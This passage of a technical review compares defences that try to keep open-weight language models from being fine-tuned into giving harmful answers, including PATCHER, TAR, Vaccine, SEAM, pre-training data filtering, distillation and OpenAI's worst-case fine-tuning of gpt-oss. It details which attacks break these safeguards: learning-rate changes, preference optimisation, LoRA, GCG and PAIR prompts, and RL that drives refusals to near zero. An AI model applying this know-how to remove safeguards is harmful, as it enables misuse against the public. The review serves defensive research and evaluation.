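Doubling the attacker's learning rate raises PATCHER's average from 20.9% to 44.7%, but adds only about 6 points for ordinary safety training. This change takes an attacker a few seconds and removes most of PATCHER's lead in the main test. PATCHER's developers acknowledge this potential threat and suggest simulating attacks with several learning rates and optimisers. The gradual start that Qi and colleagues used to break TAR was not especially effective against PATCHER, whose protection does not seem to depend on disrupting the first few steps.

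PATCHER loses almost all of its advantage when the attacker uses direct preference optimisation, with the harmful answer as the preferred response and the model's own refusal as the rejected one. PATCHER trains the model against a simulated attack that only makes harmful answers more probable and never pushes refusals down directly. Under the preference attack, the probability of refusals dropped sharply after about 500 steps.

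At the low learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a rank-32 LoRA attack mostly failed, scoring 1.3% against ordinary safety training and 0.7% against PATCHER. Because the attack was weak even against ordinary safety training, PATCHER's low figure is little evidence of a strong defence. After LoRA fine-tuning, the PATCHER model scored only 16.6% on school mathematics, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning. Its developers think that training a model to be insensitive to weight changes may also make it hard to improve with small, harmless changes. But the ordinary safety-trained model scored 16.0% in the same LoRA test, so PATCHER's insensitivity can't be the whole reason.

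After full-parameter fine-tuning on general instructions mixed with harmful examples, the model trained with PATCHER scored 41.9% on MMLU, and the model with ordinary safety training scored 35.7%. With programming instructions instead, the scores were 29.8% and 26.0%, and random guessing would score 25%. PATCHER preserved at least as much general ability as ordinary safety training in these tests, but that is a modest standard when the ordinary model is close to guessing.

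PATCHER also helped against prompt attacks, which try to get around refusals without changing the model's weights. GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text to add to the request, succeeded on 15.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 53.5% after ordinary safety training. PAIR, which uses another language model to keep rewriting the request, succeeded on 53.5%, compared with 95.5%. Latent adversarial training, which is meant to resist prompt attacks, did about as well against PAIR (55.0%) but much worse against GCG (47.0%). The GCG search ran for only 50 rounds, so a longer search might succeed more often.

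### TAR's result as a baseline

TAR's 91.2% on AdvBench is weak evidence that simulating fine-tuning left the model much easier to attack than ordinary safety training did, because the set-up differed from TAR's original in several ways.

The PATCHER paper used TAR's official code and its method for refusal, but changed the conditions. TAR's refusal version was meant to strengthen a safeguard that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had, and here it started from a model with no safety training. To give the methods similar budgets, the paper allowed TAR 250 outer updates, each with a 64-step attack, or 16,000 simulated steps in total. Ordinary safety training had 15,000 updates to teach the model to refuse. Counting the simulated attack steps toward TAR's budget is fair as a measure of compute, but it left TAR very few updates to teach the model refusal from scratch.

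PATCHER's developers also gave TAR's tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used in their biosecurity experiment, instead of the 0.1 from their refusal experiment. They reduced the simulated attack's batches from 64 examples to 4, so each attack covered only 256 examples. They searched over settings for Vaccine and Booster but describe no such search for TAR.

Other results in the same paper suggest that this TAR model was unsafe before anyone fine-tuned it. With ICA, which puts a few examples of harmful answers in the prompt, it answered 40.5% of AdvBench requests, compared with 12.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After the attack with the Muon optimiser, the TAR model answered 52.1% of requests, while the ordinary model answered only 7.1%. Since the attack did so little damage to the ordinary model's refusals, the TAR model's high figure is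 easier to explain by refusals that were weak from the start.

TAR's large deficit on the smaller models does not appear on Llama3-8B. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR at that size, so they used a model that TAR's developers had released. It did better than ordinary safety training on AdvBench (80.8% against 90.7%) and HEx-PHI (76.2% against 91.3%), and worse on BeaverTails (64.8% against 48.3%). The comparison is not exact because the released model was built on Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama.

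*TamperBench* tested TAR without promoting a rival defence. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, its reimplementation of TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B. It also tested a model released by TAR's original developers. After malicious attacks, that model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

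These results are much closer to the small benefit for refusal that Tamirisa and colleagues reported than to a 35-point increase in harmful answers. They also show how much a baseline can differ from the method it is named after. *TamperBench* includes a second version of TAR, copied from the code for Targeted Vaccine, in which the simulated attacker takes one step of plain gradient descent instead of 64 steps of AdamW.

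## Six defences under continued fine-tuning

In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences by lengthening the actual attack, rather than the attack that the defender simulates, as PATCHER's developers did. They fine-tuned defended models on harmful answers, kept every setting fixed, and measured each model's harmfulness and capability at intervals. Five of the defences are the low-compute ones described earlier (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster and CTRAP), and the sixth is SDD.

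### Two strategies and four templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences into two strategies, which they call anchoring and self-destruction. The twelve anchoring defences, including MLAC and TAR, are meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. The three self-destruction defences (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) let harmful training proceed but are meant to make it ruin the model's general ability.

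*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, which trains a model so that its gradients on harmful data and on ordinary data point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful data then raises the loss on ordinary text. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises its loss on harmful data before release, so that an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

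In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, such as a note on J.K. Rowling in reply to a request about cyberbullying. They expect later harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's ability to answer any prompt, because it has to make good answers less probable.

The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by how they represent the future attacker. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones.

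| Template | Objective | Defences | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Limited changes to weights or activations |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA | The activations as they are before release |
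| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA | A short simulated attack |
| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD | A link between harmful and ordinary behaviour, trained before release |

Here $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers. $R_{\text{purge}}$ removes usable structure from the activations on harmful text. $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack, and $R$ scores that model on whatever property the defender wants it to have. LoX strengthens the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced, without any further training. KT-IPA maps the activations on harmful text onto random targets and then trains against simulated attacks, so it belongs to two templates.

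The categories overlap. The survey lists AntiDote under bounded changes in its tables but describes it as a look-ahead defence in its text. Either label is defensible because AntiDote trains against generated LoRA patches.

### The argument from a finite attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness. The defender builds the protection around a limited region, a particular set of activations, a short attack or a trained link. Nothing enforces those conditions once the weights are public, so an attacker who keeps training will eventually move outside them.

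SEAM shows how this could happen. Write $g_h$ and $g_c$ for the gradients on harmful and ordinary data. One small harmful step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about

$$\Delta L_c\approx-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c,$$

which is positive while the two gradients oppose each other. After the step, the model has new weights and both gradients have changed. SEAM trained them to be opposed at the released weights, and the attacker's loss contains no term that would keep them so. The opposition may persist for thousands of steps, or it may fade after fifty.

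These defences therefore have no guarantee of holding, but the argument does not establish when any of them will fail. Protection can extend well past the conditions used in training: TAR simulated 64 steps, and its developers still found a plateau at 500. No defence can withstand unlimited compute, so its value depends on how much more compute an attacker needs to overcome it, which has to be measured.

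### Plotting success against effort

Researchers studying adversarial images learned to make this measurement after many of their defences had failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the number of steps it takes, and adding steps until the curve flattens. If doubling the steps raises the success rate, the shorter attack had not converged and made the defence look stronger than it was. The paper adds that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

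They also ask for a second curve showing the attack's success rate against the size of the change the attacker may make to the picture. It should continue until the attack always succeeds, because an attacker with no limit can swap in a different picture. For unlimited attacks, they recommend reporting how large a change was needed, since the success rate should be 100%.

Fine-tuning combines the two curves. Each extra step lets the attacker search more thoroughly, as in the first curve, but it can also take the model further from its released weights, as in the second. A flat stretch is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for pictures, because the curve may rise again later. The more useful number is the cost of success. If $H(z_n)$ and $C(z_n)$ are the model's harmfulness and capability after $n$ steps, one can define

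$$N(h,c)=\min\{\,n: H(z_n)\ge h\ \text{and}\ C(z_n)\ge c\,\},$$

the number of steps an attack needs to produce a model at least as harmful as $h$ and as capable as $c$. Dividing this by the same number for the undefended model shows how many times more work the defence causes. If the attack never gets there during the test, the result is only a lower bound on the cost.

Zloczower and colleagues plot the inputs to this calculation in what they call cost curves. The horizontal axis shows how many tokens of harmful text the attacker has trained on. One curve shows harmfulness and another shows capability, with the undefended model plotted alongside.

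### Design of the 72 runs

The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. The researchers applied each of the six defences separately to every model, then attacked each defended model at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. This gave 72 runs on defended models. They also ran 12 attacks on the undefended models.

The attacker had 9,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers from BeaverTails and no harmless data. It trained a rank-16 LoRA for three epochs with a batch size of eight, a total of 3,375 steps. The researchers saved the model at 21 points, close together at the start and further apart later.

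At each point the model answered the same 1,000 harmful prompts, none of them from the attacker's data. StrongREJECT, a language model trained as a judge, scored every answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

This is a simple attack, not adapted to any of the defences. A defence that fails against it would presumably fail against a better attacker too, but one that withstands it might still fail against a better attacker. The defences' failures are therefore more informative than their successes.

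Sharpness-aware unlearning needed the most adaptation. Its developers had designed it to remove biosecurity knowledge, so the researchers retrained it to suppress harmful answers. They trained this version as a rank-8 LoRA on two weight matrices in each layer. The attacker's rank-16 LoRA covered both matrices, so in principle the attacker could cancel the whole defence using half of that LoRA's rank.

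### Harmfulness and capability after 3,375 steps

Harmfulness was higher at the end of fine-tuning than at release in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to final harmfulness. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

The average rise of 0.372, on a scale from 0 to 1, is substantial for this attack, which brought an unprotected Llama-3.1 only to 0.528. Stronger attacks brought undefended models of similar size to between 0.86 and 0.90 in *TamperBench*, which used the same scoring method with different prompts and tuned each attack to the model.

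"All 72" is a less demanding test than it sounds, because it counts a rise of 0.022 the same as one of 0.520. The published figures for individual runs show how much the outcomes differed:

| Run at learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | Capability at release | Capability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
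| VAA on Qwen3 | below 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model more harmful and more capable than the one the developer had released.

VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate, so the defence worked on this model throughout testing. But it would also make the released model much less capable for every user. Before any attack, the VAA model scored 0.425 on capability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the defence had removed more than half of the model's margin over random guessing.

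The low score may not come entirely from refusals, because answers too poor to be useful also score low on StrongREJECT. VAA's success also did not extend to Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where it ended above 0.51, as the other defences did.

In the attack on Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped to about chance level. Under the usual threat model, the attacker has failed at that point, but an attacker can keep any checkpoint and would choose one from before the collapse if it was harmful and capable enough.

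CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of collapse but did not do so on Zephyr. The attacked model stayed mostly intact, losing 0.073 of its capability, and became almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1. In the other run, a defence that was supposed to keep the model safe destroyed it, so a defence's intended strategy is a poor guide to how it will fail.

### Length, data and learning rate

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it. For most runs, even "delay" may overstate their effect, because harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model.

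That timing also complicates the claim that longer training is what erodes the protection. The first pass lasted 1,125 steps, and each step used eight examples the model had not seen before. Steps and distinct examples therefore increased together, and only the second and third passes added steps without adding new examples. If most of the damage occurs in the first pass, either more data or more training could explain it. In its developers' tests, PATCHER weakened when the attacker had more examples, but kept its advantage when the attacker repeated a fixed set for longer.

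Booster's earlier testing suggests the same thing. In its developers' longest test, the attack ran for 5,000 steps, compared with 3,375 in Zloczower and colleagues' attack. But only a tenth of the examples in the developers' test were harmful, so the model saw 250 different harmful examples 20 times each, or 5,000 showings in all. Zloczower and colleagues' attack used 9,000 different harmful examples and 27,000 showings, more than five times as many.

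Vaccine and Booster come from research on fine-tuning services, so this experiment attacks them outside their stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack shows a defence's limits but does not refute its claims. By that standard, the experiment shows that the two defences offer little to someone releasing open weights, but it does not show how they perform in a fine-tuning service.

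The checkpoints are also a poor guide to the least training a successful attack needs, because the learning rate schedule was planned for the full run. The rate started at zero, rose over the first 337 steps and then fell. Someone who intended to train for only 150 steps would raise it much sooner and would probably get further. To measure $N(h,c)$ properly, a tester would have to tune a separate attack for each training budget.

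*TamperBench* tested Booster against attacks of two strengths. Under the weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, Booster with tuned settings lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, which was full LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher for every version of Booster on all three models. Two attack strengths are too few to show in detail how protection changes as attacks get stronger, but testing only the weak one would have made Booster look successful.

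### Implications for min-max training

Each of the 72 runs used a single random seed, and all used the same dataset and objective. Earlier re-tests of RepNoise and TAR showed that changing the seed can alter a result substantially. One seed is enough to establish the broad pattern, which recurs across four models and six defences, but not to rank defences that finish 0.012 apart. It is also weak evidence that VAA on Zephyr is an exception, since another seed or another set of harmful examples might get past it.

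The researchers chose the settings for four of the defences, including VAA, partly by accuracy on the same 600 questions they later used to measure capability. The capability scores for those defences may therefore be slightly too high.

The evidence on min-max training with an inner adversary that needs little compute is fairly direct. On most of the models, none of the five defences of this kind preserved refusals through 3,375 steps of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. *TamperBench* supports this result with different data and tuned attacks. After those attacks, models defended with Booster or SDD had average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

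SDD does not simulate an attacker, so its failure is evidence about self-destruction rather than min-max training. The failure also shows how misleading a short test can be. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their protected Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, and none of its answers received the highest harm score. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, as they had intended.

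The experiment is only suggestive about defences trained against a longer inner adversary, because the six did not include TAR, which simulates 64 steps, or PATCHER, which simulates 300. Both also train against full-parameter fine-tuning, whereas every attack here used LoRA. The general argument applies to them, since they too simulate a finite number of steps, but it does not show whether they would fail after 500 steps or 50,000. The best evidence on TAR still comes from the re-tests that attacked it directly, and the only tests of PATCHER are its developers' own.

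SEAM was also not among the six, but its developers, Wang and colleagues, report better results than the six defences achieved. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser and the amount of harmful data, and used both LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. No attack produced a model with both a harmfulness score above 10% and an average capability above 30%. However, their standard attack lasted only 250 steps, and they did not test attacks that target a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities.

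The experiment tested whether models give harmful answers, and the researchers had adapted even the unlearning method to that purpose. The 72 runs therefore provide no evidence about how quickly continued fine-tuning would restore knowledge that training had suppressed.

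## Filtering the training data as a comparison

Most of the defences described so far start from a language model that already has the dangerous capability and try to stop an attacker from bringing it back. A developer who controls pre-training can instead leave out the text that teaches the capability. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover a capability it already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests this by leaving out text on biology relevant to biological weapons, using models nearly as large as the one TAR protects.

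### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, also included scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction data. They trained one model on all of this data and the others on filtered versions of it.

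The full filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass straight through, as about 92% of the web pages did.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which checks the rest and rejects those that look hazardous.

The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist flags, which is 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the web pages the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing documents and removes 5.0% of them.

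Discarding so much text also removes harmless material. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites these figures as evidence that good labels are the main difficulty with filtering. The share of flagged documents that are hazardous is probably much lower on the open web, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous and very few web pages are. With its threshold set at 0.5, the classifier rejected only 0.94% of the pre-training documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed.

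Filtering needed 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. It took a larger share of processor time: filtering ran for a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100s, while training ran for about five days on 128. That is still a modest addition for a developer about to train a model, but a developer who has already trained one would have to repeat the whole run on the filtered data.

### What an ignorant model scores on WMDP

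O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than the 25% baseline implies. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers therefore also reported scores on the other 868 questions. In a third version, called cloze, the model is never given the options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

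| Model | All biology questions | Without the 405 guessable ones | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering brought the cloze score to about chance and lowered general accuracy by at most two points, far less than the 12.6-point drop with TAR on biosecurity.

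The first column shows that a working model trained on almost no text about the subject still scores about 40% on the full test, though some of that score may come from text the filter missed. TAR's biosecurity model scored between 24% and 30% after most attacks. A working model would probably not score that low just because it lacked knowledge of the subject, so the scores fit the earlier evidence that attacked TAR models are damaged.

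### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous-subject papers that accompany WMDP. The attack went through the papers twice, for 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran it twice with full-parameter fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the defences added after training, but they show the scores after attack only as curves.

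Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either. This is better evidence that the models lack the knowledge than a low score alone, since fine-tuning on harmless text had restored suppressed knowledge in TAR's model. The Wikipedia test was easier to pass, though, because the text used on TAR's model was about biology.

O'Brien et al. also compiled the largest attack budgets in earlier work that used fine-tuning to elicit hazardous biology from models with at least a billion parameters. Their list includes four studies already discussed, as well as Hu et al. (2024), Sheshadri et al. (2024), Łucki et al. (2024), Che et al. (2025), Qian et al. (2025) and Muhamed et al. (2025).

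| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 |
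| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

They warn that such budgets are hard to compare, because the models, texts, context lengths and other settings differ. Each number is the largest from any experiment in its study, so the numbers in one row may come from different runs. The table shows how long the attacks ran, not how long they needed to succeed. Counting steps alone exaggerates the differences. *Deep Ignorance* used ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues, but its batches were smaller, so its attack may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

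O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was also small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pre-training. They expect good data to be the attacker's main bottleneck, and note that building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. But the attack data consisted of published papers, so an attacker would mostly pay for the expertise to choose them.

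### Two challenges to the result

The attack used only one learning rate, which is a concern because TAR's protection depended heavily on that choice. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights so that each model gave the same answers but responded differently to training. Depending on how the weights were rewritten, the filtered model's advantage vanished or reversed within 293 updates. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

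The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The runs were short, and the main comparison measured how quickly the models learned their training answers. On held-out questions, the fastest attack on the filtered model still ended somewhat below the fastest one on the unfiltered model. The accompanying proof shows more generally that missing knowledge alone cannot guarantee a slow attack. It constructs a model that contains no information about the right answers but still learns them in one gradient step, because everything else needed to learn them is in place.

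Filtering also looks much weaker when recovery is measured differently. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to a billion parameters, and counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens, equivalent to about three steps of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while WMDP tests factual knowledge. The unfiltered model was also small, which made it easier to match.

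Glarou and Jaggi's method adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of pre-training, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the removed medical text. This raised the attacker's requirement to 2.09 million tokens, whereas applying RMU to the finished filtered model raised it only to 0.15 million. The method does not simulate an attack, but it shows that the timing of suppression can matter a great deal.

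Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may also help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters this way. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. The factor for document filtering was about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, but they were measured on models that had not been attacked.

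### Filtering combined with an inner adversary

O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, which they considered computationally demanding and delicate. They did test one defence with an inner adversary, which combines circuit breaking (called Representation Rerouting in TAR's refusal tests) with latent adversarial training. The adversary changes activations rather than weights and takes four optimisation steps per update.

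Without filtering, circuit breaking performed about as well with the adversary as without it. Both versions matched filtering before any attack but were much less resistant to fine-tuning, and circuit breaking quickly failed even under harmless fine-tuning. When added to filtering, both versions helped against prompts containing worked examples and attacks on the activations, and may have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether simulated fine-tuning would further protect a filtered model.

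### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training by moving only the wanted behaviour into new weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) does this with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

Their first experiment shows why new weights matter. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted capability, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly. Under a 500-step attack, it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the oracle's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. A loss computed only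 on the released models' outputs would be nearly the same for this student and the fine-tuned bilingual model, so it would not reflect how quickly each learns Korean under attack, which is also the argument for simulating an attack during training.

In practice a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pre-training, and they reduced this by starting from a partly damaged copy of the teacher:

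$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the original weights the developer gives up. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining required. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

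Lee and colleagues ran the attacks at ten learning rates and counted the attacker's best result at each point. Sharpness-aware unlearning and RepNoise both weakened considerably by 500 steps, while UNDO held up better. The researchers did not include TAR in the comparison because they could not find settings that kept a TAR model usable.

These results come from very small models whose unwanted capability was a whole language or half of basic arithmetic. On WMDP, with Gemma-2-2B, UNDO improved on the unlearning methods it started from, but it balanced resistance and general ability no better than the other defences did. It also lost nearly five points on MMLU with $\alpha=0.25$. With $\alpha=0.6$, the value used in the main comparison on small models, the MMLU score fell to chance and distillation did not restore it.

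Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pre-training data. Repairing the small language model had taken about 35% of its data at $\alpha=0.6$. The same share of Gemma's data would be 700 billion tokens, more than *Deep Ignorance* used to train a model from scratch.

### What removal cannot prevent

A model that lacks knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no defence held when the models were fine-tuned and then tested with the abstract in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although the attacker could search for them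 too.

An attacker can also fine-tune the model on the material that was filtered out. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use capabilities. Filtering protects best when the excluded material is hard to obtain, but published data is often easy to obtain.

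Other capabilities have no separate body of text to remove. Writing malware takes largely ordinary programming skill, and a filter broad enough to prevent it would also ruin the model as a programming assistant. Refusal is similarly hard to instill by filtering, because complying with a request is a general habit. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and were more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for tendencies that need no particular knowledge.

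### When to simulate the attack instead

For a new open-weight model and a well-defined body of hazardous facts, the evidence for filtering is stronger than the evidence for any defence trained against simulated fine-tuning, despite the recent challenges. Filtering also damages the model much less.

Adversarial training makes more sense than filtering when the model already exists. Applying TAR to Meta's eight-billion-parameter model took eight processors and no access to Meta's training data, whereas training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about five days on 128 faster processors. Someone adapting another company's model can't filter its pre-training data, and a developer who discovers a dangerous capability just before release may not be able to afford another pre-training run. Refusal safeguards also require training after pre-training, whether or not that training simulates an attack.

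Distillation is a reasonable alternative for developers who already plan to train a smaller model from a larger one, because applying unlearning to the larger model first would add little to the cost.

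## Fine-tuning by evaluators

Developers also use fine-tuning to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. Before a release, they can train a copy of the model on dangerous tasks, as an attacker would, and test how capable it becomes. Prompting alone can underestimate these capabilities, because the model may refuse or the chosen prompts may not bring out everything it can do.

### What a score after fine-tuning shows

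The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The evaluator collects questions with good answers, splits them at random into a training set and a test set, trains the copy to reproduce the answers in the training set, and scores it on the test set. Because the split is random, a model that underperforms on the test questions for some reason other than inability probably also underperforms on the training questions, where training penalises underperformance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out this reasoning and its assumptions.

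Write $S(a(\theta))$ for the score after fine-tuning procedure $a$. The evaluator tries a set of procedures $\mathcal A_{\text{eval}}$ and reports the best score. An attacker who has the weights and similar resources can run the same procedures and others besides, so

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{eval}}}S(a(\theta))\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{att}}}S(a(\theta)).$$

The evaluator's result is a minimum for what an attacker who can fine-tune the model could reach. It is an upper estimate only if the evaluator has better data, more skill or more compute than the attacker. Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of the two sides' labour and skill, and doubts that any test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer who keeps the weights private can repeat the test as methods improve and add safeguards if the score rises. After an open-weight release,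 the developer can still repeat the test but can't withdraw the weights.

The upper estimate is more reliable for a model that outsiders can only prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on 65 models, nearly all of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology. The better of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. The fine-tuning runs used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, so more fine-tuning might have removed some of the exceptions. But all the models share one base, so the result may not hold for others, and the five exceptions mean that fine-tuning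 gives an estimate rather than an upper bound.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much better equipped than any in the tests of tamper resistance.

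The evaluators relied mainly on reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat successful attempts at a task. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability with only mild tuning of the settings. For biology, the evaluators also trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned. The training material included public and internal biology datasets, as well as laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

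In biology, testing only the released model would have been misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, though it remained well short of experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the internal tests and lower on the others. On external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

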